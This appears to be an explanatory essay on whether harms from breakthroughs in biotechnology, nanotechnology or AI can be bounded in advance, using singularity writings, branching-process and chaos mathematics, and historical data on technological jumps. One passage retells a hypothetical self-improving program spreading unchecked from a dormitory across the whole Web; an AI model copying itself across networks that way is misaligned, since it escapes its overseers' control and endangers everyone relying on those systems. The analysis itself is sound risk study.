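# Polycatastrophic technological change: can the consequences of breakthroughs in biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI be limited in advance?

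## What the claim says

Technological change is polycatastrophic when any of several fields, alone or in combination, can start a catastrophe by routes that nobody had fully listed beforehand. The word is rare and has no settled definition. The idea comes from writing on the technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes faster than people can follow or foresee, usually because greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Some writers on the singularity expect change in that period to be nonlinear, with effects out of proportion to their causes, and erratic, with jumps that the earlier trend did not indicate. They also expect chance to play a large part. If they are right, a breakthrough in any of several fields could have consequences that nobody can limit in advance.

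In biotechnology, a laboratory might alter a virus, which might then escape and spread from person to person. Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, might produce a tiny machine that builds copies of itself. In AI, a program might improve its own code and take over one computer after another through the network. All three products would keep spreading after their makers stopped work.

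The consequences of many older technologies are easier to bound in advance. A dam that fails cannot release more water than its reservoir holds, so planners can map the land that a failure would flood and decide who may build there. The map gives them a useful bound, meaning a limit that is justified before the event and low enough to guide a decision. The world's population is always a limit on the number of deaths, but it is too high to help anyone decide how to run a laboratory. The claim is that nobody can find a useful bound for the virus, the machine or the program.

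### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technological progress. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

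Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, did the most to spread the name. A mathematics lecturer who also wrote science fiction, he described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that it would break with the past. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while humans can test it in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals. Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Whether superhuman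 intelligence would make the future unknowable is a separate dispute.

The science fiction writer and critic Damien Broderick made the opacity central. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, named the event after the shape of the curve and placed it where the future starts to go "completely opaque". A single technology tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off. Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, imagined a series of such curves, each taking over as the one before it flattens, with the whole series speeding up. Someone living through it would have no pattern to reason from and no particular accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima to deplore in advance. Of all the singularity writings, this passage comes nearest to the polycatastrophic claim, because Broderick gives up on listing the possible disasters.

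*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares the careful versions of the idea and finds that they all include superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Some people who build AI now claim that the period has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so in July 2026, although he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description includes acceleration but lacks the discontinuity that the polycatastrophic claim requires.

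### Neighbouring terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide, and writers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. Both terms describe how bad an outcome is. Polycatastrophic change is a situation that might lead to such outcomes, though with luck they could all be avoided.

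Polycatastrophic change is most easily confused with polycrisis. A polycrisis consists of crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes the causal mechanisms, and *Understanding polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) reviews the definitions. A 2022 definition by Scott Janzwood and Thomas Homer-Dixon, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Polycrisis*, requires at least three systemic risks that interact. Polycatastrophic change requires no interaction. The term is meant to cover a catastrophe caused by a single escaped, altered virus even if AI and nanotechnology caused no harm in the same decade, provided those two fields could also have started a catastrophe.

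### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction, because its steps are scattered through the writings of Vinge, Broderick and others.

1. Several fields can each start a catastrophe.
2. The effects of a breakthrough are out of proportion to its causes.
3. Progress comes in jumps.
4. Chance decides which breakthrough comes and when.
5. Some of the products copy or spread themselves.

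Therefore nobody can set a useful bound on the consequences in advance.

Singularity writers name several fields, but mostly as rival candidates for the same event. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from the book *Clock of the Long Now*, collects the candidates. Nanotechnology enthusiasts expect the turning point to be the "assembler", a tiny, fast machine that can copy itself. Others expect computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to speed each other up until they merge, and Vinge looks to machine intelligence that directs its own progress, or to an Internet that becomes aware. But a technology that starts the singularity would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. All four of Vinge's routes pass through superhuman intelligence. If that were the only way to disaster, a safeguard there would cover every field, and the number of fields would hardly matter. The assembler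 supports the first premise better because a self-copying machine, like a virus, could do harm with no intelligence behind it.

Vinge compares the disproportion between cause and effect to an avalanche, since even the largest starts from something small. He took some comfort from this, because people set the initial conditions and so might nudge events in a better direction, though it may not be clear which nudge is right. Catastrophe theory gives the idea a precise mathematical form. The Santa Fe Institute's *catastrophe theory* entry defines it as the study of nonlinear systems in which a small change in some parameter makes an equilibrium appear or vanish, so that the system's behaviour shifts suddenly and by a large amount. "Catastrophe" here implies no harm, and the sudden shifts tend to fall into well-defined geometrical patterns when enough parameters are considered together. A contributor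 to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* objected to Vinge's premise on practical grounds, arguing that every runaway meets a "resistive term" because nothing works perfectly and glitches and power failures will interrupt it.

The usual model for jumps is biological. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) likens technological breakthroughs to the origin of species under punctuated equilibrium, the theory that long quiet periods separate short bursts of major change. *Towards Sustainable Future by Transition to the Next Level Civilisation* extends the comparison to civilisation as a whole and holds that civilisation is very close to a "bifurcation point", an abrupt change of unprecedented scale. But jumps need not come faster and faster. The 2014 paper cites a prediction that technological milestones will become less frequent, and a claim that the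 rate of innovation is already falling.

The singularity writers are also inconsistent on this point. Vinge based his dates largely on progress in computer hardware, which he said followed an "amazingly steady curve". Broderick wrote of science's "discontinuities", but also reported that the largest known prime numbers, plotted on a logarithmic scale since 1951, fall on a remarkably straight line. Both men used smooth trends to argue that the singularity is coming, then argued that nobody can see past it because the trends will break. Both may be true if the break comes only at the end, but then evidence that the trends have been smooth is not evidence that they will break.

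The premise about chance conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and research could reduce it. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Broderick asked how anyone could guess what an engineer will come up with in her laboratory ten years from now. Both remarks are about what people do not know, and neither shows that the process is random. Vinge gave chance a fairly small role, since he thought the economic and military rewards of automation are so great that the singularity will happen if it can.

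Dan Clemmensen, a singularity enthusiast whom Broderick quotes at length, gave a better reason for giving up on dates. He argued that if technology grows exponentially or faster, most of the change needed to bring on the singularity will happen in the last year before it. If technical capacity doubles every year, for example, the final year adds as much as all the earlier years together, and a forecaster working ten years ahead has seen about a thousandth of the eventual total. The prediction horizon, the time beyond which forecasts of a given kind are no better than guesses, would be short. Clemmensen nevertheless forecast that the singularity would happen before 1 May 2006. Broderick thought the date was preposterous, though he found the reasoning persuasive.

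Self-copying is what makes the conclusion most frightening, because the harm no longer depends on how much was released. Spread is usually measured by the reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies or cases that each existing one produces. If R is 2, a single copy leads to more than a billion in the thirtieth generation. The spread dies out if R is below 1, since each generation is on average smaller than the last. Broderick retells Clemmensen's own story of how this could happen with AI. A student tries out a program that improves software, and at two in the morning it improves itself. It spreads to the other machines in his dormitory, then across the campus by about four, and by six it is running on the whole Web. The economist Robin Hanson called this wishful thinking, arguing that computers had been joining the Internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff.

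### Four things one might want to limit

"Nobody can limit the consequences" has at least four meanings, because a person might want to limit the size of the harm, its probability, its kind, or its reach in time and place. Size is how many people die or how much is destroyed. Kind is what happens to the people affected. Vinge thought human extinction was one possibility but that there might be worse, and pointed to the various ways people treat animals. A harm can also be very large without reaching everywhere. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, which meets the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, but it did not reach the Americas.

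A bound on the probability of an accident need not limit the harm it could do, and vice versa. Suppose two laboratories have each proved that the chance of an escape is at most one in ten thousand a year. The first keeps a microbe that cannot survive outside the room, so an escape could kill at most the ten people who work there. The second keeps a virus that spreads between people and could kill up to 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives an expected harm of at most 0.001 deaths a year for the first laboratory and 8,000 for the second. Conversely, the first laboratory's limit of ten deaths per escape would hold even if the microbe escaped every week.

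In nearly every year, the second laboratory would harm nobody. Its risk has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total expected harm. Decades without an accident would suggest that one is unlikely, but would not change the figure of 80 million.

The argument's premises bear on different limits. If several fields can each start a catastrophe by routes nobody has listed, it is hard to bound the kind of harm. Jumps and chance make it hard to put a probability or a date on a breakthrough. Disproportion and self-copying mainly threaten bounds on size and reach. Someone who thinks that technology moves smoothly and that its next steps are fairly easy to guess may therefore reject two of the five premises and still have no useful bound on how many people an escaped virus would kill.

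## Why unpredictable does not mean unlimited

Setting a bound on what will happen is often much easier than forecasting it, because a bound only has to rule some outcomes out. Proponents of the singularity argument treat the two tasks as one. They reason that change will be nonlinear, erratic and partly random, so nobody can forecast it, and therefore nobody can limit it. Simple mathematical models are a good way to test that last step, because one can work out separately what is predictable in them and what is limited.

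### Nonlinear systems

In his 1873 essay *Science and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny difference later. In an unstable system, a tiny change can make a sizeable difference within a finite time, so nobody can predict its future from approximate knowledge of its present. Maxwell called the places where this happens "singular points". His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a word that starts a war and a spore that blights all the potatoes.

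Maxwell added that all such systems store potential energy, which a very small amount of work may release. The energy released bears no fixed proportion to the work. But the amount stored limits how much can be released, although Maxwell did not draw that conclusion. A one-tonne rock 500 metres above the valley floor can release about 4.9 million joules, a little more than a kilogram of TNT, whether frost or an earthquake starts it. Which valley it ends in may depend on a nudge too small to measure. The mathematician Étienne Ghys (2012) points out in *The Butterfly Effect* that the motion is still not chaotic, since the rock goes downhill and eventually stops.

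The limit covers only the rock's own energy. If the rock breaks a dam, the water behind it adds to the total, and a planner who didn't check for a dam will have set the limit too low. With the spark and the spore, nearly all the energy comes from outside the cause, from the timber and the potato fields. To set an upper limit on the harm, planners have to survey what the cause could set off, because they can infer little from its size.

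A fold bifurcation, one of the sudden shifts that catastrophe theory describes, is a simple way for a steady state to vanish. Suppose that a quantity x changes at the rate r + x − x³, where r is an outside pressure that rises slowly. When r is 0, x has stable resting points at −1 and 1, and an unstable one at 0, where it balances like a ball on a hilltop. If x starts at −1, its resting point and the unstable point move towards each other as r rises, and they meet near x = −0.58 and disappear when r reaches about 0.385. The quantity then rises to the other resting point, which by then is at about 1.15. A rise in r from 0.384 to 0.386 therefore moves x by more than 1.7, and x won't return to the lower resting point unless r falls below −0.385.

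Anyone who knows the equation can compute the size of this jump before it happens, but someone who has only watched x near −1 cannot tell whether the other resting point is at 1.15 or at 1,000.

Robert May's *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (1976) reviewed a still simpler kind of equation, used in ecology for animals that breed once a season. If N is this year's population, next year's is N(a − bN), where a is the growth factor when animals are few and b measures the effect of crowding. A change of units turns this rule into the logistic map, x → ax(1−x). With a = 4, a population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, then 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02.

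Suppose an observer measures the starting value with an error of one in a million. The error roughly doubles at each step, on average. After 10 steps it is about a thousandth, and after 20 steps it is as large as the whole range of x, so the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten steps. Yet x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, because each new value is 4x(1−x), and x(1−x) is largest when x is 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

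May also gives the long-run density of x within the interval. It is proportional to 1/√(x(1−x)), so x spends about 20% of its time above 0.9. An observer who cannot predict the fiftieth value can still say that it will not exceed 1 and has about a one in five chance of exceeding 0.9.

In May's equation, the limit comes from the nonlinear term. If b is 0, there is no crowding, and any population with a above 1 grows exponentially forever. That growth is linear in the technical sense, because doubling the starting population doubles the population at every later date. It is also perfectly predictable. So whether a system is predictable does not determine whether it has a limit.

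x is guaranteed to stay within the interval only while a is at most 4. If a is 4.01, x can reach 1.0025, after which the formula produces negative numbers that fall towards minus infinity. May interprets this as extinction. Folds also occur in the logistic map, where they are called tangent bifurcations. When a passes about 3.83, a stable cycle of three values suddenly appears amid irregular motion, but x cannot rise above a/4, or about 0.96, either before or after the change.

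The weather seems to behave similarly. In *Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1972) asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He reported that small errors in the coarse pattern of the weather tend to double in about three days, so halving them would extend the forecast by about three days. Errors in fine detail, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours and then seem to spread to the coarse pattern. But Lorenz also proposed that tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and at most change their order. He thought that weekly average temperatures and rainfall totals might be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern itself. A builder in Texas can use the frequency and strength of tornadoes without knowing their dates.

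Lorenz described disturbances within a climate that stays the same. A new technology may be more like a change of climate, in which case the frequencies of past events are a poor guide to future ones.

For some nonlinear systems, mathematicians can prove a limit on a quantity without computing any of the system's paths. Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2019), in *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, look for an auxiliary function that is always at least as large as the quantity and never increases as the system evolves. The quantity can then never exceed the function's starting value. In one of their examples, a quadratic function is enough to prove that a variable stays below 1. The variable's true maximum is about 0.3006, and a polynomial of degree eight gives it to nine significant figures.

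Such functions are often hard to find, and none exists if the quantity grows to infinity in the period considered. This happens in some nonlinear systems. For example, if x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², it becomes infinite at time 1. We therefore cannot tell whether a system has limits just from knowing that it is nonlinear. We need its equations, or at least enough of them to find what stops the growth.

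### Jumps that arrive by chance

The standard model of erratic change is a Poisson process, in which jumps occur independently of one another at a fixed average rate. Suppose a certain kind of accident follows this model and happens once every five years on average. A decade has two such accidents on average, with about a 14% chance of none and a 1.7% chance of six or more. Nobody can predict when the next accident will happen, and a long gap since the last one doesn't change its probability. But if no single accident can cost more than $10 million, a decade's accidents can cost more than $50 million only if there are at least six, so the chance of that is at most 1.7%.

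This bound is weaker than the interval in the logistic map. Twenty accidents in a decade are very unlikely but possible, so any ceiling on the total has some probability of being exceeded. An insurer can accept that risk, but even a small probability may be too high when nobody could recover from the harm.

The bound also depends on knowing the average rate and the largest possible size. If the only evidence is five accidents in 25 years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 15 years to one in two years. The worst accident so far is an even poorer guide to the worst possible one, particularly if accident sizes have a heavy tail. Both problems come from the short record rather than from the randomness of the accidents, which the model handles well.

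### Different remedies for chance and ignorance

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) illustrates aleatory and epistemic uncertainty with a levee. Uncertainty about the highest water level in the coming years is aleatory, while uncertainty about the levee's strength is epistemic, because the levee can withstand a definite water level but the engineers do not know what it is.

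The remedies therefore differ. People can prepare for the river's variability by building the levee higher, keeping houses off the land behind it, or sharing the losses through insurance. More years of measurement would help them choose the height, but *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains that data can improve the estimated probabilities without removing the variability itself. If people don't know how strong the levee is, the obvious remedy is to test it, because adding a metre to the top would help little if the base is rotten.

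Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends partly on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) supports this view, citing the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who held that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a particular model. For example, May remarks that when a is close to 4, the output of the logistic map is not very different from a series of coin flips. An observer who sees only the numbers will reasonably treat them as chance, while one who knows the rule will treat them as the result of an unknown starting value. *Position* (2025) adds that an uncertainty may be irreducible only within the class of models an analyst has chosen, and a better class may reduce it. Calling a breakthrough "a matter of chance" may therefore mean only that nobody has a good model of it.

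Some ignorance is much harder to remove than a levee engineer's. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) calls it "deep uncertainty" when people have little hope of agreeing on how to quantify what they do not know. The properties of a technology that nobody has invented are probably deeply uncertain in this sense.

Researchers disagree about how much damage a wrong model does. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that it leaves a forecaster worse off than a wrong starting value does. A forecaster with a perfect nonlinear model can give probabilities instead of a single prediction, but if the model is even slightly wrong, they argue, the forecaster can't rely on those probabilities. This supposed sensitivity to small errors in the model has been called the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect.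 *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) doubts the analogy and disputes the claim that a model close to the truth may still forecast poorly.

A small error in a model can ruin its forecasts but barely change the bound it gives. A forecaster who uses a = 3.99 in the logistic map when the true value is 4 will soon get nearly every value wrong, but will underestimate the largest possible value by only 0.0025. Leaving out the crowding term is a far worse mistake, because the population in the model would then have no limit. When setting a bound, slight inaccuracies therefore matter less than the possibility that the model lacks a mechanism that stops or starts growth.

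People can sometimes act safely before they understand a hazard. In Maxwell's day the conditions under which gun-cotton explodes were "far from being well known". Maxwell wrote that chemists aimed less to predict its explosions than to find a kind that had never yet exploded in given circumstances, even with small irregularities in how people made and stored it. They did this by long and repeated experiments. The method works for gun-cotton because a test explosion destroys one batch and perhaps one shed, but it is much less attractive for something that copies itself, whose damage could spread beyond the test.

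### Things that copy themselves

Suppose one copy of something with reproduction number R escapes. Mathematicians call the growth of its family a branching process. The first copy makes R others on average, those make R² between them, and so on, so the average total, including the first copy, is T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … When R is below 1, this sum is finite. Each of the first copy's offspring starts a family with the same average total, so T = 1 + RT, which gives T = 1/(1−R). The average total is 10 if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99.

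An unlucky release may produce far more than the average of 10 copies. But at most 1% of releases can produce 1,000 or more, because if more did, those cases alone would push the average above 10. So the average gives a probabilistic bound, as it did for the accidents.

When R is above 1, the average total is infinite, but a particular release may still die out. How often this happens depends on how the number of offspring varies. That number is often assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, which fits when a copy has many independent opportunities to reproduce and a small chance of success at each. Let q be the probability that the family started by one copy eventually dies out. This happens only if the families started by each of its offspring also die out, which for Poisson offspring gives q = e^(−R(1−q)). The solution below 1 is about 0.82 when R is 1.1 and 0.42 when R is 1.5, so growth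 takes off in about 18% and 58% of cases, respectively.

| R | Average total from one release | Chance that growth takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.01 | infinite | 2% |
| 1.1 | infinite | 18% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 58% |

Chance gives some protection when R is just above 1, but much less when releases are frequent. With R at 1.1, a single release dies out 82% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent releases keeps spreading is about 86%.

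A small error in R makes little difference when R is far below 1. If the true value is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average total is 2.5 instead of 2. Near 1, the same error can determine whether the average is finite. If a laboratory estimates R at 0.95, give or take 0.1, the average total is 20 at the estimate and about 7 if R is 0.85. If R is 1.05, there is no finite average and about a 9% chance of unlimited growth. The figure of 20 is therefore not a useful bound, even if it is derived correctly.

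Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, warn against acting on quantities that are optimal only inside an imperfect model, and the same objection applies to 1/(1−R). The formula assumes that every copy has the same R. If R is 0.9 but one new copy in a thousand is a variant whose own R is 1.5, the formula no longer holds. An average release makes nine new copies, so it has a little under a 1% chance of producing a variant, which then has a 58% chance of growing without limit. Roughly one release in 190 would therefore start unlimited growth. Measuring R on the original copies, however carefully and for however long, would not reveal this unless a variant happened to appear.

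Growth is unlimited in the model, but real copies need hosts, materials or machines, and R falls as these become scarce, much as crowding slows growth in May's equation. In a simple epidemic, where people mix evenly and anyone who recovers stays immune, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies the same equation as the chance of take-off. That share is 18% if R starts at 1.1 and 58% if it starts at 1.5, or about 1.4 billion and 4.7 billion infections in a world of 8 billion people.

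Both numbers are well below the world's population, but still too high to reassure anyone deciding whether to open the laboratory. The cap is useful only when the resource is scarce. If a program can run on only one model of machine and 500 of them exist, it can take over at most 500 machines, whatever its R. Maxwell's spore is likewise limited to potatoes, though it can blight all of them.

A cap on resources also gives no early warning. At R = 1.5, the first twenty generations would look much the same whether the resources could support a million copies or a trillion.

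### Which premises carry the weight

If a machine makes exactly one copy of itself every day and never breaks down, its numbers double daily, limited only by the supply of raw material. Anyone can forecast how many there will be on any date. The process involves no nonlinearity, jumps or chance, so three of the five premises are false of this machine, yet it could still do as much harm as anything the singularity writers describe.

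Suppose a technology is nonlinear, erratic and random but does not copy itself or set off anything that does. People can usually set some bound on its consequences, even if only a probabilistic one, but they need to know what stores of energy or other resources it can draw on and how large its jumps can be. The argument that no bound can be set therefore depends mainly on self-copying and on an unstated premise that nobody knows the right model.

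Consequences can still be usefully bounded when a technology copies itself, provided that R is reliably well below 1 or the supply of hosts is small and known. Ignorance is a serious obstacle, and *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) describes how lack of knowledge about a system limits engineers' ability to obtain useful performance bounds. But research can reduce ignorance, so ignorance is better evidence that nobody can set a bound yet than that nobody ever could. It is hardest to reduce for a breakthrough that has not happened, because there is nothing to measure.

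The other premises matter mainly because they make ignorance worse. If several fields can each start a catastrophe, people need a sound model for every one of them, because a bound on an escaped virus does not apply to a self-copying program. If progress comes in jumps and by chance, a product may be in use before anyone has time to measure its R.

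## Does technology advance smoothly or in jumps?

Some singularity theorists expect change to be smooth. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects technology to advance extremely fast, but along a curve that people can extrapolate. Other writers expect growth to slow down as technologies mature. Only a third group, which favours the model of punctuated equilibrium, accepts the premise that progress comes in jumps. The history of costs, speeds and sizes gives some evidence about who is right.

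### Three pictures of progress

Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for making the next, a theory he calls the law of accelerating returns. Success also attracts money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of revenue a year, so it could spend far more on research. He estimated that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, and that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. On the second estimate, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The later part of this growth would look like a break in history to people living now, but he insists that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

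Part of Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted the wait until the next milestone against how long ago each one happened, using logarithmic scales for both, and the points fall near a straight line. A steady exponential would appear as a curve on such a chart. The straight line means that each wait was a roughly constant share of the time between the milestone and the present. Life began some four billion years ago, and complex cells appeared about two billion years later. The personal computer was nearly 30 years old when Kurzweil's book appeared, and the Web had come 14 years after it. In both cases the wait was about half of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. If that pattern were exact, infinitely many milestones would arrive before the chart's end date, which is the date when Kurzweil drew it.

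A bias in memory seems likely to explain why milestones appear to come faster over time. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list of milestones made in any year will tend to show the gaps between them shrinking towards that year. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend, but all the list-makers could share this bias.

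An S-curve, or logistic curve, also starts out looking exponential. A quantity x with a ceiling L grows at the rate kx(1 − x/L). While x is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and x grows by nearly the same percentage each year. When x reaches a tenth of L, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which may not show up in noisy data. Absolute growth is fastest at half of L, the inflection point, and slows from then on.

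The physicist Theodore Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, treats the logistic curve as a natural law and argues that it therefore gives better long-term forecasts than simple curve-fitting. He has also used the curve to argue against the singularity. According to *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014), Kurzweil expected computers to perform 6 × 10²³ operations a second by 2045 and eventually 10⁵⁰ or more, while Modis thinks they will level off at about 10²⁵. Kurzweil's figure for 2045 is 6% of Modis's ceiling, so on these numbers the two curves would still be almost indistinguishable in that year. An S-curve is therefore little reason for reassurance about the years before 2045.

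S-curves have also failed. In 1977 Cesare Marchetti used them to describe how the world's main energy sources replace one another, and they fitted more than a century of data. Deviations began in the mid-1960s and grew, though supporters had expected them to disappear. Modis concedes that the old picture no longer holds, and says that wars, ill-conceived government decisions and major technological breakthroughs can all make a society deviate from its curve. Breakthroughs are a large exception, since they are what the singularity writers are worried about.

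In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire expects the overall pace of change to pass an inflection point, and cites two precedents. For more than 10,000 years, world population followed a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. It left that curve in the 1960s, when annual growth peaked at about 2.2%. Discoveries in fundamental physics came fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century and have slowed since. A very long acceleration can evidently end, though neither precedent measures technology as a whole.

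### How well past costs predict later ones

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead a past trend is useful for forecasting. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then chose dates in the past, forecast later costs from the six years of data up to each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

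Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock. Without the shocks, the cost would fall by the same percentage every year. This is a general form of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. With the shocks, a bad year is never made up, because the next year's fall starts from the higher cost. The forecaster simply extends the average change of the last m years.

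Let K be the usual size of a yearly shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, and it dominates in long forecasts because the error from a slightly wrong slope grows every year. With m = 5, as in most of the tests, the typical error is about 1.5K after one year, 4.5K after five, 7.7K after ten and 14K after twenty.

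The squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond could explain most of the difference by assuming that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next, and the corrected model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. They also found little evidence of heavy tails. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, whereas accelerating returns would have made them fall faster.

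A predictable trend can still leave a wide range of outcomes. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980 and cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The corrected model gives a middle forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18, in 2013 dollars. It gives about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013.

The fastest-moving technologies were also the hardest to forecast. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% in an average year, but an ordinary shock could more than double it or cut it by more than half. For polystyrene, an ordinary shock was about 9%. Knowing how much an industry has produced may not improve forecasts much. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units ever made, while Moore's law predicts it from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds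 that when one forecast misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

This is good evidence against the idea that technological change is erratic in general. But every product in the data already had several years of recorded costs. The method cannot forecast when a technology will first appear, because there are no earlier costs to extrapolate.

### Looking for jumps in historical records

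Average costs may hide jumps because they combine many factories and many small improvements. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers records such as the tallest structure and the fastest Atlantic crossing. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

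They examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Record | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
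| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of an Atlantic crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

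On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, and 32% of the trends had at least one. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and were deliberately looking for discontinuous ones (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those jumps were large and robust, as the paper assumes for comparison, the share of technologies with one would be 8%.

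These results do not fit the view that most progress comes in bursts, but they do fit a milder version of it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed their growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old growth rate.

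The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth of British warships was closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and Grace reports that it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one than the *Great Eastern*.

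Some jumps come from steady trends that cross a threshold, so a change may seem erratic only because the observer followed the wrong trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, the record jumped to reflect years of improvement in speed. Missiles are an even clearer case, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across. Grace points out that an observer could plausibly have predicted the jump of 1957 from the speed of rockets, though not from the Atlantic record alone.

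Nuclear weapons are harder to describe as a smooth advance. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as effective as TNT, by weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. They relied on a physical process that scientists had only recently discovered, and earlier trends in explosives showed no sign of it.

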